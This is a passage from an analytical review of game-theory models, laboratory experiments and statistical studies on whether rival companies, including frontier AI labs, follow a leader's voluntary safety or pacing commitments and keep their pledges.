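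The labs would not keep to a common pace voluntarily. A racing lab accepts another month's delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard, a running total of the danger, by at least *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*. Here *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the reduction they would require under a common rule, *κ* is how strongly the odds depend on a month's head start, and *π* is the prize's share of the total value. With Gan's numbers, the racing lab requires a reduction of 3 × 0.0025 + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or about 0.083. Under a common rule, the labs would require only 0.0025, because none of them would lose ground. The best common pace is therefore so slow that any one of the three labs could gain a great deal by speeding up.

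Gan took some of the inputs behind these percentages from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed the others. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the gap in risk between racing and a common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. Two features of the model matter more than these inputs for whether rivals follow. First, the chance of survival multiplies everything else, so one lab's safer conduct never encourages its rivals to take more risks. The model therefore omits the effect Hoel described and may make the rivals' response look too favourable. The second feature works in the other direction. Each lab chooses its speed once and keeps to it, so no lab can punish another for breaking a promise, and it is unsurprising that the promise fails.

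### When rivals can answer back

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a constant speed *g*, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate *α* and shrinks with its rival's at a rate *β*.

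The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single number for how dangerous it is to race from the point where capability and safety are level. If it is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms race and cannot sustain a slower pace. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not. Between these thresholds, either racing or pacing can happen, and each firm does best by doing what it expects the other to do.

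One of their examples has *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 1/2, which puts the two limits at 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9. A firm with a small lead slows to the speed of safety research while its rival races to catch up. If the rival keeps racing after it draws level, and the leader races again too, the leader earns 0.340 for each unit of its initial profit rate, compared with 0.345 if it had raced from the start. If the rival slows down once it has drawn level, their formulas give the leader about 0.370. In this example, then, the leader loses about 0.005 by slowing if the rival keeps racing, and gains about 0.025 if the rival slows too.

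In both versions the rival races at first. So if a company speeds up in the months after a leader slows down, observers can't tell from that alone whether it is exploiting the leader or closing the gap before it slows down too.

Fudenberg and Koh also show how a voluntary pace can hold when each firm will race forever if the other breaks it. When racing is a credible threat, this works if and only if both firms prefer permanent pacing to permanent racing. The promise that fails in Gan's model can hold here because the other firm notices a breach and responds.

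A rival has to notice in time, though, and companies can build models internally months before releasing them. When the effective hazard is between the two limits and never rises too high, pacing survives only if the delay before rivals find out is short enough. With a longer delay, a firm can build a lead that its rival can't take away. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators as a way to shorten the delay.

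In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing more about rivals makes a race more dangerous because teams use the information to decide how much to skimp on safety. Fudenberg and Koh's firms use it to catch cheating, so the two findings may not conflict. An evaluator could in principle confirm that a company is keeping to its promised pace without revealing how good its unreleased models are.

It can be rational to pause even when a rival will race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that can either pause or race. Both pause if they think the danger is enormous, and both race if they think it is small. Two other situations lie between these. In the first, called Trust, each country would pause if it were sure the other would. In the second, called Subversion, the country in front pauses because it fears a catastrophe and will probably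 win anyway, while the one behind races because it sees a chance to overtake. A promise to pause from the leader might be enough to persuade the other country to pause under Trust, but under Subversion it would only confirm to the country behind that it has a chance to overtake.

### How long a lead lasts

The risk a leader takes by pausing depends on how quickly its rivals catch up. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this for two countries, with a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader. Once the leader stops, the follower has less left to learn from it as the gap narrows, so the follower's progress slows. A six-month lead can therefore take more than six months to close.

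The lead lasts (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*)/*u* times its original length, where *u* is the speed at which the follower gains by learning from the leader, divided by the speed of its own research. With *u* at 3.9, a six-month lead lasts about twelve months. Gan assumed the twelve-month figure, which comes from the AI Futures Project, and worked backwards to find that the follower must get about four-fifths of its progress by learning from the leader. If only half of its progress came from the leader, *u* would be 1 and the same six-month lead would last a little over eight months.

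Slowing down is much safer than stopping. A leader that keeps advancing at least as fast as the follower's own research is never overtaken. In Gan's main example, this takes only 0.86% of the leader's computing power, compared with 50% at full speed. The figure is this low partly because the follower learns most of what it knows from the leader.

If both countries pause, the danger of cheating grows with time, because they keep adding computing power. A follower that secretly resumed work at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch up, but one that resumed after two years would need only 5.7. In Gan's example, the two countries can sustain a voluntary agreement for about 19 months, after which the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth. The 19-month figure rests on illustrative payoffs, but a promise to pause becomes harder to keep as computing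 power grows.

### Political reasons to move first

A company may also lead in order to forestall regulation. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) argue in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* that voluntary restraint can do this because citizens who want a new law have to organize and campaign for it, which is expensive. Suppose a law would be worth 10 to them and the campaign would cost 4. If the industry voluntarily takes steps worth 7 to them, the law would add only 3, which is less than the campaign would cost. The researchers took rising membership of conservation groups as a sign of a greater threat of regulation, and found that firms reduced their toxic chemical releases where membership rose.

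When companies restrain themselves to prevent regulation, their restraint can be either a substitute or a complement. If one big company's measures are enough to prevent the law, its rivals are spared too and can free ride, so its restraint substitutes for theirs. If most of the industry has to act, each company's effort is wasted unless enough others join, and rivals have a reason to follow. Companies may also appear to follow one another when each is only responding to the same threat of regulation.

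A company may instead want the law to pass. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, showed that a dominant firm can profit from a rule that raises every firm's costs, including its own, provided it hurts rivals enough. Suppose a safety requirement adds 2 per unit to the dominant firm's costs and 10 per unit to its smaller rivals' costs. The rivals produce less, and the market price rises by 5. The dominant firm then makes 3 more per unit, so its profit rises even if it sells no more than before. Unlike a price war, this strategy can pay immediately and doesn't require any rival to go out of business.

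Innes and Sam (2008) mention both motives as possible reasons for companies' voluntary pollution cuts. A company's lobbying helps to tell them apart. One that wants to forestall a law will cite its promise as proof that no law is needed, while one that wants to raise its rivals' costs will ask the government to make the promise compulsory. Amodei did ask for this, and critics suspected that the 2026 calls to slow down were attempts at regulatory capture. But a company that believed its promise was useless unless others shared it would make the same request. Compliance costs are better evidence, since a company can gain an advantage by raising its rivals' costs only if the rule costs it less than it costs them.

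A shared reputation gives companies another reason to care what their rivals do. The management scholars Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett (2002) described this problem as a "reputation commons". When the public can't tell careful firms from careless ones, an accident at one firm damages the reputation of all of them.

The example of A and B shows why this makes leading harder. The penalty *p* fell entirely on the laggard, and B matched A once *p* exceeded 3. If the public blames both companies equally when one of them races, B bears only half the penalty, so the total has to exceed 6 before B will follow. A bears the other half even though it didn't race. A leader that can't persuade its rivals to join therefore has good reason to make the difference visible, for instance by admitting outsiders who can vouch for it, so that the blame falls on the laggard again.

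### Making the promise believable

None of this works if the rivals don't believe the promise. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling argued that people can gain power over others by limiting their own freedom. If an army burns the bridge behind it, an enemy who sees this knows that the army can't retreat and will have to fight. By the same reasoning, a company should make its promise impossible to break, or ensure that breaking it would hurt the company.

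For restraint, though, an unconditional commitment can be the wrong choice. In the example of A and B with no reputational penalty, if A binds itself to restraint whatever happens, B believes it, races and earns 9, while A gets 3. B can exploit A safely because A has given up the threat to race again, which kept both firms restrained in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

A conditional commitment solves this problem. Suppose A promises to restrain itself if B does, and to race if B doesn't. B can no longer earn 9, and it earns 6 by joining or 4 by refusing, so it joins. If B refuses anyway, A still earns the 4 it had at the start. A therefore avoids the loss from restraining itself alone and doesn't need customers or employees to punish anyone.

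B still has to believe both halves of this promise. The threat to race is easy to believe because, if B races, A earns 4 by racing too and only 3 by holding back. The promise to hold back is harder to believe, because A could earn 9 by cheating once B has committed itself. Outside checks can make that promise believable even if they are imperfect. If A earns only 4 whenever B discovers the cheating in time, catching it 60% of the time is enough to make cheating no better than honesty. In Gan's example with two countries, where cheating is less tempting, 32% is enough.

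AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks AI companies' safety commitments, recommends conditional commitments for measures that would be good if every leading company took them but burdensome and ineffective if only one did. The company would promise to act once it has assurance that all the others will, and explain how it could get that assurance. The explanation makes it harder for a company to avoid acting by setting a condition that nobody could meet.

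Two companies that each promise to hold back once the other does can both keep their word while racing forever. To prevent this, someone has to collect the promises and set a date when they all take effect, much as a treaty comes into force once enough countries have ratified it. With six companies, the promises must also specify how many others have to join. If each company requires all five others, a single refusal releases everyone. If each requires only four, the agreement can survive one refusal, but the company that refuses can keep racing while the other five slow down.

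## Laboratory experiments on leaders, pledges and tipping

The models explain when rivals should follow a leader. To test how often people actually do, economists use the public-goods game. Each member of a group receives some money and chooses how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter enlarges and divides equally among all the members. The group earns the most if everyone puts in everything, but each member is tempted to free ride by keeping their own money and still taking a share of the pot.

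In a typical version, four people get 20 tokens each, and every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four. Someone who contributes a token loses 0.6, while the group as a whole gains 0.6. If nobody contributes, each person ends with 20 tokens, and if everybody contributes everything, each ends with 32. To study leading by example, the experimenter picks one member at random to contribute first, in view of the others, and compares these groups with groups whose members all choose at once. Both kinds of group otherwise face the same conditions, so a shared cause can't explain the difference between them.

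### Four-fifths of the way

*Leading-by-Example* (Eisenkopf and Kölpin, 2021) pooled the data from 14 experiments of this kind. Leaders contributed 59.6% of their money on average, and followers contributed 47.8%, about 80% as much as leaders. People in groups without a leader contributed 37.9%. A separate meta-analysis, *Leading-by-example in public goods experiments* (Eichenseer, 2023), found that followers gave 79% as much as leaders and that leaders benefit less than their followers.

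Very different outcomes can produce that average. If a leading AI company has five rivals, they could reach 80% by each doing four-fifths of what the leader does, or by four matching it fully while the fifth does nothing. Having four companies match the leader would be a success for a commitment to embedded evaluators, but might not be enough for a commitment to pacing.

The leader's influence also depends on the size of the group. In Eisenkopf and Kölpin's data, each additional member reduced the leader's effect by about 5 percentage points. By their simplest estimate, a leader raises contributions by about 17 points in a group of three, 11 points in a group of four, and less than 1 point in a group of six. This is a reason to doubt that six companies would follow by example alone. But only two of the 14 experiments used groups of six, and the effect shrinks partly because larger groups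 contributed more even without a leader.

Contributions fell as the experiments went on, with or without a leader. But groups with a leader kept their advantage, and leaders didn't cut their contributions any faster than followers did.

### What followers expect of one another

Gächter and Renner (2014), in *Leaders as Role Models for the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods*, studied how a leader's example influences other players by asking players what they expected the others to contribute. They had 96 students in Erfurt play the four-person game for ten rounds, half of them in groups with a leader, and paid extra for accurate guesses.

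In the opening round, followers who saw a generous leader expected the other followers to be generous too, and gave roughly what they expected the others to give. After that, their expectations depended more on what the other followers had given than on what the leader gave. When the leader gave one token more, a follower expected about 0.37 tokens more from each of the others. When the other followers had given one token more in the previous round, the follower expected about 0.52 more. So if the followers give 5 tokens less than before and the leader responds by giving 5 tokens more, each follower will still expect about 0.7 tokens less from the others.

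Groups that started badly therefore tended to stay bad, and a leader could do little to improve them. Followers gave 1.63 tokens less than their leader on average, and the leaders gradually lowered their own contributions. Groups with a leader averaged 9.64 tokens and those without averaged 10.24, a difference small enough to be due to chance. With only 12 groups of each kind, the experiment could easily have missed an effect as large as the one Eisenkopf and Kölpin found in their pooled data, which include this experiment. Its findings on expectations suggest that once a leading company has made its commitment, rivals may learn more from what the second and third companies do than from the leader repeating itself.

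### When the leader knows more

A leader's example has more influence when followers think the leader knows something they don't. *Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games* (Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund, 2007) tested this with 192 students in Nottingham, who played 18 rounds in pairs with changing partners. Each player could take 40 pence or contribute to a joint project. Each contribution paid both players the same amount, which was equally likely to be 0, 30 or 60 pence.

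When a contribution is worth 30 pence, the contributor loses 10 pence and the partner gains 30, so the pair gains overall. In some sessions only the leader knew what a contribution was worth, and in others both players knew. The table shows how often each player contributed when it was worth 30 pence.

| | Follower can't see the leader's choice | Follower sees the leader's choice |
|---|---|---|
| **Only the leader knows the value** | | |
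| Leader contributes | 15% | 75% |
| Follower contributes | 29% | 64% |
| **Both know the value** | | |
| Leader contributes | 16% | 27% |
| Follower contributes | 27% | 9% |

An uninformed follower who sees the leader contribute can infer that the project pays either 30 or 60 pence. The average is 45 pence, more than the 40 pence from not contributing, so copying the leader makes sense. Across all rounds, uninformed followers copied a contribution 80.6% of the time. Visible leadership raised total contributions by 50%, and both players earned more as a result.

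When both players knew that the project paid 30 pence, followers copied a leader's contribution only a third of the time. At that rate a leader just breaks even, paying 10 pence for a one-in-three chance of receiving 30. Most leaders didn't contribute, and when they didn't, no follower did either. Overall, letting followers see the leader's choice made no significant difference.

An AI company that has seen alarming behaviour in an unreleased model may know something its rivals don't. If so, the rivals would learn something from its decision to slow down. They may learn little from it if they have similar models and similar worries.

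Potters and colleagues changed the pairs after every round, though, which gave players little chance to return a favour. The experiments that Eisenkopf and Kölpin pooled kept groups together, and leaders in those groups did raise contributions on average, even without private information. AI companies are more like those groups, since they face the same few rivals year after year.

### Holding back from harm

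Slowing down means refraining from something profitable, which may feel different from paying into a shared pot. Moxnes and van der Heijden (2003), in *The Effect of Leadership in a Public Bad Experiment*, studied this with 12 groups of five. Each player divided 20 tokens between a harmless project, which paid 0.4 per token, and a harmful one, which paid 0.7 per token but cost every member of the group 0.1 per token. Each player earned 8 if everyone avoided the harmful project and 4 if everyone put all their tokens into it.

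The leaders worked for the researchers, who had told them to set a very good example. They put only 3.10 tokens on average into the harmful project. Followers put in 13% less than when they played without a leader. The leaders gained from this reduction, but less than they gave up by holding back.

*Leading by Example to Protect the Environment* (van der Heijden and Moxnes, 2011) reports a follow-up with 19 groups in which ordinary players could lead as they liked. Over the first ten rounds these leaders put 14.79 tokens into the harmful project, nearly five times as much as the instructed leaders in the earlier experiment. Yet their followers put in 15.53, hardly more than the earlier followers' 15.38, so an outstanding example did little more than a mediocre one. The researchers suggest that two countries going halfway would probably achieve more than one going all the way, and the same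 could be true of two AI companies that each slow down a little. However, these results come from two separate experiments, although the students were from the same school and took part at about the same time.

The follow-up also tested whether the leader's cost of holding back affects how followers respond. In half the rounds, leaders could hold back for free. Leaders held back more in those rounds, but for each token they held back, a follower held back only 0.08 tokens, compared with 0.20 when restraint was costly for the leader. Rivals may likewise respond little to a commitment that costs the leading company nothing.

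Even a response rate of 0.20 is too low for the leader to break even. A leader who moves 10 tokens out of the harmful project gives up 2 in earnings. At that rate, each of the four followers then moves 2 tokens, and the leader gets back only 0.8. Van der Heijden and Moxnes (2000), in *Leadership and following in a public bad experiment*, had calculated that the leader would break even at a rate of 0.5.

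### Example and authority

In the experiments so far, leaders could only go first. In *Leading by example with and without exclusion power in voluntary contribution experiments*, Gueth, Levati and colleagues (2007) found that leading by example raised contributions, and that contributions rose further when the leader could also exclude a group member.

Gürerk and co-authors gave leaders the power to reward or punish individual members. Both powers raised contributions more than leading by example did, and adding a good example to them brought no further improvement. So leaders may raise contributions mainly through authority, and their example may add little once they have it.

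An AI company can't fine a rival or expel it from the market. It could perhaps exclude a rival from a club whose members get benefits such as early warning of dangerous behaviour in one another's models, if competition law allows it. Otherwise, customers, employees or governments have to provide the rewards and punishments.

### Pledges when nobody knows where the danger lies

The games described so far have no point at which disaster strikes. Researchers who study climate negotiations add one and let players announce what they intend to do. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports one such experiment with 240 people in groups of six. Each player starts with $40 and pays $0, $2 or $4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the account falls short of a target, all the players lose 90% of their remaining money. Before the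 first and sixth rounds, each player proposes a total for the group and pledges a contribution of their own, but neither is binding.

When the players know that the target is $120, keeping a pledge is in their own interest. Suppose all six promise $2 a round, which adds up to exactly $120 and leaves each with $20. A player who secretly holds back $2 causes the group to miss the target and ends up with $2.20 instead of $20.

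Now suppose that the target could be anywhere between $0 and $240, with every amount equally likely. If everyone keeps the promise, the chance of disaster is 50% and each player can expect to end with $11. A player who holds back $2 raises the chance of disaster by less than one percentage point and can expect to end with about $11.94. Every player therefore now gains by breaking the promise. Each has a reason to keep giving less until everyone gives only $2 in the whole game, and each can then expect to end with about $5.50.

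People behave much as this arithmetic predicts. According to the same paper, earlier experiments found that groups cope when they know where the danger point is and fail when they are uncertain. In one of these, from 2012, Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg found that uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be did much less harm than uncertainty about where it would begin. In 2011 Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues gave some players more money than others and found that pledges made groups much more likely to succeed, as did early generosity by the richer players.

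This is bad news for voluntary pacing, because nobody knows how capable an AI has to be before it becomes uncontrollable. A frontier safety framework can name a specific capability at which companies must act, and companies that named the same one would share a definite threshold. But they would have chosen that threshold themselves, so if one company crossed it and came to no harm, the others would have a reason to doubt it.

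Talking seems to help those who already want to cooperate. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that when players could share how they felt about the game and its prospects, cooperative players kept contributing even after the group had fallen behind. Free riders ignored the messages. An executive's appeal might therefore strengthen the resolve of rivals already inclined to slow down but have no effect on the rest.

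### Overturning a convention

Some experiments test what it takes to change a convention that a group has already adopted. In 2018 Damon Centola and colleagues reported in *Science* that a committed minority could overturn such a convention. *The emergence of consensus*, a review of the theory, describes a model in which even a single committed individual can convert everyone else.

The committed minority is an imperfect model for Anthropic, because a convention is easier to change than a race. Conventions involve strategic complements, so once most drivers have switched to the other side of the road, the rest have a strong reason to switch too. Slowing down may be a strategic substitute, meaning that when some companies slow down, the others have less reason to. The comparison fits shared technical standards better. If four of six companies let evaluators run the same tests and publish the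 results in the same format, the other two will find it awkward to explain why nobody can compare their models with the rest.

James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Simon Siegenthaler showed in a 2021 experiment that groups can keep following a harmful norm even when everyone would gain from changing it. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* gives one reason: moving early often hurts those who do it, even if everybody wants the change.

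How quickly others act may matter as well as how many do. *Collective patterns of social diffusion are shaped by individual inertia and trend-seeking* reports an experiment in which 148 people in 20 small groups chose repeatedly between two options, after seeing what share of their group had chosen each in the previous round. Models that ignored people's tendencies to repeat their last choice and to favor the option gaining popularity described individual behavior unrealistically. Granovetter's thresholds depend only on how many others have acted. If companies also follow trends, two rivals that make a commitment in the same week may move a third that would have ignored them if they had made it two years apart.

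### From students to companies

The results most likely to apply to companies are those in which players act out of self-interest. Followers in the basic public-goods game follow the leader even though they lose money by doing so. Eisenkopf and Kölpin explain this by assuming that some people dislike being better off than others who have contributed more. A board that answers to shareholders is less free to act on such feelings, so companies may well do less than four-fifths of what their leader does. The uninformed followers in Nottingham didn't need a sense of fairness to follow, because after seeing the leader contribute they earned an average of 91.0 pence by copying and 85.9 pence by refusing. Players who know where the danger point is also keep their pledges out of self-interest, but AI companies don't know where it is.

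The effects of stakes and time are harder to judge. The Nottingham students earned an average of £11.52 for under an hour, and the Erfurt students €6 for half an hour. People may be more generous when so little is at stake. But the players usually know which round will be the last, after which nobody can reward or punish them. Companies don't know when their last round will be, which should make cooperation easier for them. *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms* (Szekely, Lipari and colleagues, 2021) is somewhat encouraging because it found that a shared risk changed norms and promoted cooperation over a longer period.

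Laboratory experiments may also exaggerate the cost of a small step. In the experiments on harmful projects, the first token a player holds back costs as much as the last. Van der Heijden and Moxnes pointed out in 2000 that a country's first cuts in pollution should cost it almost nothing. A company's first few safety measures may also cost little, in which case rivals could easily match them and still refuse anything more demanding.

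A more serious problem is that followers in these experiments see what the leader has done, while AI companies see only announcements. In the games with a harmful project, followers even see every other player's choice after each round. A promise to admit evaluators is more like the non-binding pledges in the climate game, and becomes a contribution only when the company lets the evaluators in. Pacing is even harder to observe. Until outsiders can check what the companies do, a leader's example is therefore likely to have less influence in the industry than in the laboratory.

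Experimenters also choose their leaders at random, so the other participants have no reason to wonder why the leader went first. Amodei volunteered to go first, so rivals may wonder what Anthropic stands to gain.

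## Statistical studies of whether firms follow a peer and keep their pledges

Outside the laboratory, a leader and its rivals may act alike because the same outside cause affects them all, which makes the leader's influence hard to measure. The economist Charles Manski explained the difficulty in 1993. Members of a group may behave alike because they copy one another, because they react to what the other members are like, or because they are similar people in similar circumstances. Manski compared the researcher to someone who knows nothing about mirrors and, seeing a person and their reflection move together, can't tell which one makes the other move.

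Suppose an explosion at a chemical plant leads two other companies to spend more on safety. Each adds *u* because of the explosion and also matches a fraction *b* of the other's increase. Each company's total increase is then *y* = *u* + *by*, which gives *y* = *u*/(1 − *b*). If both add $10 million, the explosion may be the only reason (*u* = 10, *b* = 0), or each may have added $5 million because of the explosion and $5 million to match half of the other's increase (*u* = 5, *b* = 1/2). The companies' accounts would look the same in both cases. But if one company had raised its spending without any explosion, the other would have followed only if *b* was above zero.

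To estimate *b*, a researcher needs something that changes one company's conduct but does not directly affect its rivals. Economists have looked for this in shareholder votes and in retailers' pay announcements.

### Proposals that barely passed

Shareholders of American companies can propose and vote on measures that would have their company do more for the environment, its workers or the community. A proposal passes with 50.1% of the vote and fails with 49.9%, but the companies on either side of that line, and their rivals, are probably much alike. In *Peer effects of corporate social responsibility*, Cao, Liang and Zhan (2019) therefore treated the results of close votes as nearly random, and compared the rivals of companies where a proposal narrowly passed with the rivals of companies where one narrowly failed.

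In May 2010, for instance, 51.2% of the votes at the energy company IDACORP favoured a proposal to reduce greenhouse gas emissions, while 45.6% of those at Massey Energy, a coal producer, favoured a proposal on carbon dioxide. IDACORP had 55 rivals in the data and Massey had 49. None of these rivals had voted on either proposal, so the researchers could examine how they behaved afterwards. One such pair proves nothing, because coal companies differ from electricity suppliers in many ways, but the differences should average out over many votes.

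An earlier draft by Cao and colleagues covers 1,407 votes from 1997 to 2011 and 3,452 rival firms, identified by comparing product descriptions in companies' annual reports. A ratings company scored each firm by adding points for good deeds and subtracting them for harms, on a scale that ran from −4 to +4 after adjustment. In the year after a close vote, rivals of the companies where the proposal passed scored 0.16 points higher, or almost two-fifths of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much firms' scores vary. Firms of similar size that were not rivals showed no such increase.

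The rivals also tended to improve on the issue that had been put to a vote. Their environmental scores rose after a vote on the environment, and their employee relations scores rose after a vote on employee relations. But they improved by adding good deeds, such as recycling programmes, and the researchers found no significant reduction in harms. If AI companies behave the same way, a leader's example may be more likely to persuade rivals to start a testing programme or publish a report than to give up something profitable.

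Although the study covers thousands of rivals, its estimate rests on only 135 votes, those within about 16 percentage points of the 50% line. That range is wide enough to include proposals that got 35%, which did not fail narrowly. The effect remained when the range was halved, though this left even fewer votes.

The votes weren't binding either, and by one of the paper's measures, passing a proposal made a company only about 10 percentage points more likely to carry it out. If rivals responded only to what the company did, each additional proposal carried out would have had to raise their scores by 1.6 points (0.16/0.10). That is nearly four standard deviations, which is hard to believe, so either rivals were responding partly to the vote itself or the estimate is too high. The draft's results support the first explanation, because rivals improved even when a company passed a proposal and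 then ignored it, though they improved more when the company carried it out.

Rivals may also have worried about their own shareholders. When a shareholder proposal succeeds at one company, activists see that they can win, and a rival may act before anyone files a proposal against it. Rivals don't face this threat when a chief executive makes a commitment voluntarily, as Amodei did.

It is unclear from rivals' share prices why they follow a peer. Over the three days around a close vote, rivals' shares did 0.58 percentage points worse if the proposal passed. The draft interpreted this as a sign that rivals were copying other firms without considering whether it was profitable. The published article interprets the spillover as a strategic response to competition, because the shares fell most at rivals that would find it hardest to catch up.

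### What happened when large retailers raised their pay

In October 2018 Amazon announced a minimum wage of $15 an hour for all its American workers. Walmart, Target and other large retailers also announced company-wide minimums around that time. Like an AI company's commitment, these pay promises were public, expensive and voluntary, and anyone with a payslip could check them.

Large retailers that raised their minimum wages seemed at first to have many followers. NBER's *The Effects of Major Retailers Raising Their Minimum Wages* (2021) summarizes a study of about 7 million online job advertisements. When Amazon's average pay rose by 10%, other employers in the same area raised their advertised pay by 2.3%. The most common response was to match Amazon's pay, and affected employers became 17 percentage points more likely to offer exactly $15 an hour.

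Derenoncourt, Noelke and colleagues later found that this result was wrong. In a notice attached to their paper, *Spillover Effects from Voluntary Employer Minimum Wages* (2021), they explain that their method had picked up mean reversion, the tendency of unusual measurements to be followed by more ordinary ones. Suppose a café normally pays $15 but posts a single advertisement at $13 just before Amazon's announcement. A researcher who sees only that advertisement classes the café as a low payer. The next advertisement offers the usual $15, so the café appears to have raised pay by $2 in response to Amazon. When the researchers added tests designed to catch this error, the spillovers disappeared.

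In *Voluntary Minimum Wages*, Derenoncourt and Weil (2024) used payroll records, which show what employers actually pay. They studied 20 minimum-wage announcements by five retailers, each with at least 150,000 workers, and the pay of hourly workers at 2,873 other companies. A single national minimum raises a retailer's pay more in places where its wages are lower. Where all its workers earn $10, a $15 minimum raises pay by 50%, and where they all earn $12, by 25%. If other employers were following the retailer, their pay should have risen most where the retailer's rose most.

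The retailers kept their word, and a $15 minimum raised their average pay by about 10%, while the rate at which workers left fell by 15%. Other employers barely reacted. Even among those that had recently hired from a retailer or lost workers to it, Derenoncourt and Weil could rule out a spillover of more than 0.2%. To guard against the earlier mistake, they measured how low pay was several months before each announcement, so that any false rise would appear before the announcement itself. A false rise did appear in one version of the analysis, and no spillover remained after they corrected for it. The journal version, published in 2025, describes the spillovers as small and often economically negligible.

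The neighbours didn't have to respond because the retailers mostly kept their existing workers rather than hiring more, and other employers found new staff elsewhere. Rivals therefore lost little by leaving pay unchanged. They might have lost more in a market with fewer people to hire. Derenoncourt and Weil cite an earlier study in which US veterans' hospitals raised nurses' pay and neighbouring hospitals raised theirs by about a fifth as much. Researchers capable of building frontier AI are scarcer than nurses, so a commitment that helped one AI company keep its staff might put more pressure on rivals than a shop's pay rise does.

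Derenoncourt and Weil also excluded the five giant retailers, the firms most like frontier AI companies, from their sample of possible followers, so the results don't show whether Amazon's announcement influenced decisions at Walmart's head office. Their comparison of places would have missed that kind of imitation anyway, because a company that raises pay everywhere shows much the same change in every town. Hundreds of employers announced minimum wages after the clothing company Gap did so in February 2014, and there were 23 announcements or increases in 2021 alone. Derenoncourt and Weil compare this to an arms race and don't rule out a national spillover from the policies. But a national campaign for a $15 wage and a shortage of workers were affecting all these companies at once, so, as in Manski's problem, imitation is hard to distinguish from a shared response to the same pressures.

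### Rivals' carbon emissions

*Green links* (Asgharian, Dzieliński and colleagues, 2023) examined whether changes in one firm's carbon intensity (roughly, its emissions relative to its size) spread to others. It found evidence of a causal effect between competitors, which was strongest in industries that were dominated by a few firms and in which environmental issues mattered financially. Industry trends appeared to explain the similarity between customers and suppliers.

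This is encouraging for frontier AI, which is a highly concentrated industry. However, the study also found that firms with larger market shares reacted less to their peers, and every frontier company that matters for pacing is large. The study measured emissions, so it can't show whether a public target had any effect beyond that of the emission cuts themselves.

### A pledge without inspectors

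Even if rivals copy a promise, they may not change what they do. The American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is the best-studied case. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry's main US trade association adopted Responsible Care four years later, and its members promised to follow codes of practice on matters such as pollution and plant safety. For more than a decade, the programme didn't require members to have outsiders certify that they had followed the codes.

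In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared chemical firms in the programme with those outside it, using the toxic releases that plants must report to the federal government. Firms that polluted more relative to their industry were more likely to join, and after joining, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that an industry has difficulty regulating itself without explicit sanctions, because poor performers can benefit from the programme's good name without earning it.

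Dirty firms may be harder to clean up, in which case the programme would look bad even if it worked. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger addressed this problem in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), which covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. A company joins as a whole, so they used the characteristics of its other plants to predict whether a given plant would be in the programme. They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution was falling across the industry, so many members' plants were probably still getting cleaner, but more slowly than they would have otherwise.

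The method works only if a company's other plants don't directly affect pollution at the plant being studied, which is debatable. For example, a company under pressure to clean up its worst plant might take money from the rest. Still, the two studies used different methods, and neither found that the promise reduced pollution.

Responsible Care did better on accidents. In a companion study, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found that membership cut the number of accidents at a plant by more than half. One possible reason is that a publicized explosion hurts the whole industry, whereas few people notice a slow leak. Companies may keep a promise without inspectors when failure would be obvious. A catastrophe caused by AI would be obvious, but the neglected tests or rushed training runs that led up to it might go unnoticed.

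### Companies that joined late

A programme's average result can hide large differences between its members. In the Climate Challenge programme of the 1990s, American electric utilities made voluntary agreements with the Department of Energy to cut their greenhouse gas emissions. In *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (2010), Magali Delmas and Maria Montes-Sancho found that participants overall did not cut their emissions significantly more than non-participants. But utilities that joined early cut them more than those that joined late, whose participation was mostly symbolic.

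The early joiners also faced more political pressure and had closer ties to the industry's trade association. Scrutiny may therefore explain part of the difference, and a utility that joined late under the same scrutiny might have done just as much. If so, the lesson for AI is that the pressure on a company matters more than how early it joins.

Late joiners can also hurt the companies that joined before them. If outsiders see only a list of members, a utility that has spent money to cut emissions gets the same credit as one that has only signed the form. Each symbolic member makes the list less informative and gives the next utility less reason to do more than sign.

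### Whether climate targets change emissions

Newer studies of climate targets find small effects, slow effects or none. The Science Based Targets initiative, a non-profit that checks whether a target reflects a company's fair share of emission cuts, has approved many companies' targets, but approving targets is easier than making companies meet them. According to *The Impact of Carbon Targets on Firms' Carbon Performance* (2025), a small portion of the early adopters had improved four to five years later, but the effect across all adopters wasn't always significant.

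LSE's *Corporate net zero targets* reports little evidence that a long-term target leads to large or immediate cuts. But it also reports that emissions were consistent with a gradual decline, and that some of the more demanding management practices improved around the time companies adopted a target.

*Joining multi-stakeholder initiatives to fight climate change* (Romito, 2023) found a better result. It matched European and North American firms that had joined a climate initiative with similar firms that hadn't, from 2015 to 2017. Members had lower emissions, especially those that joined intending to follow the initiative's guidance. That last finding makes it hard to say how much the initiative itself achieved, because companies may join when they already plan to cut emissions, and matching firms on size and industry doesn't remove this difference in intentions.

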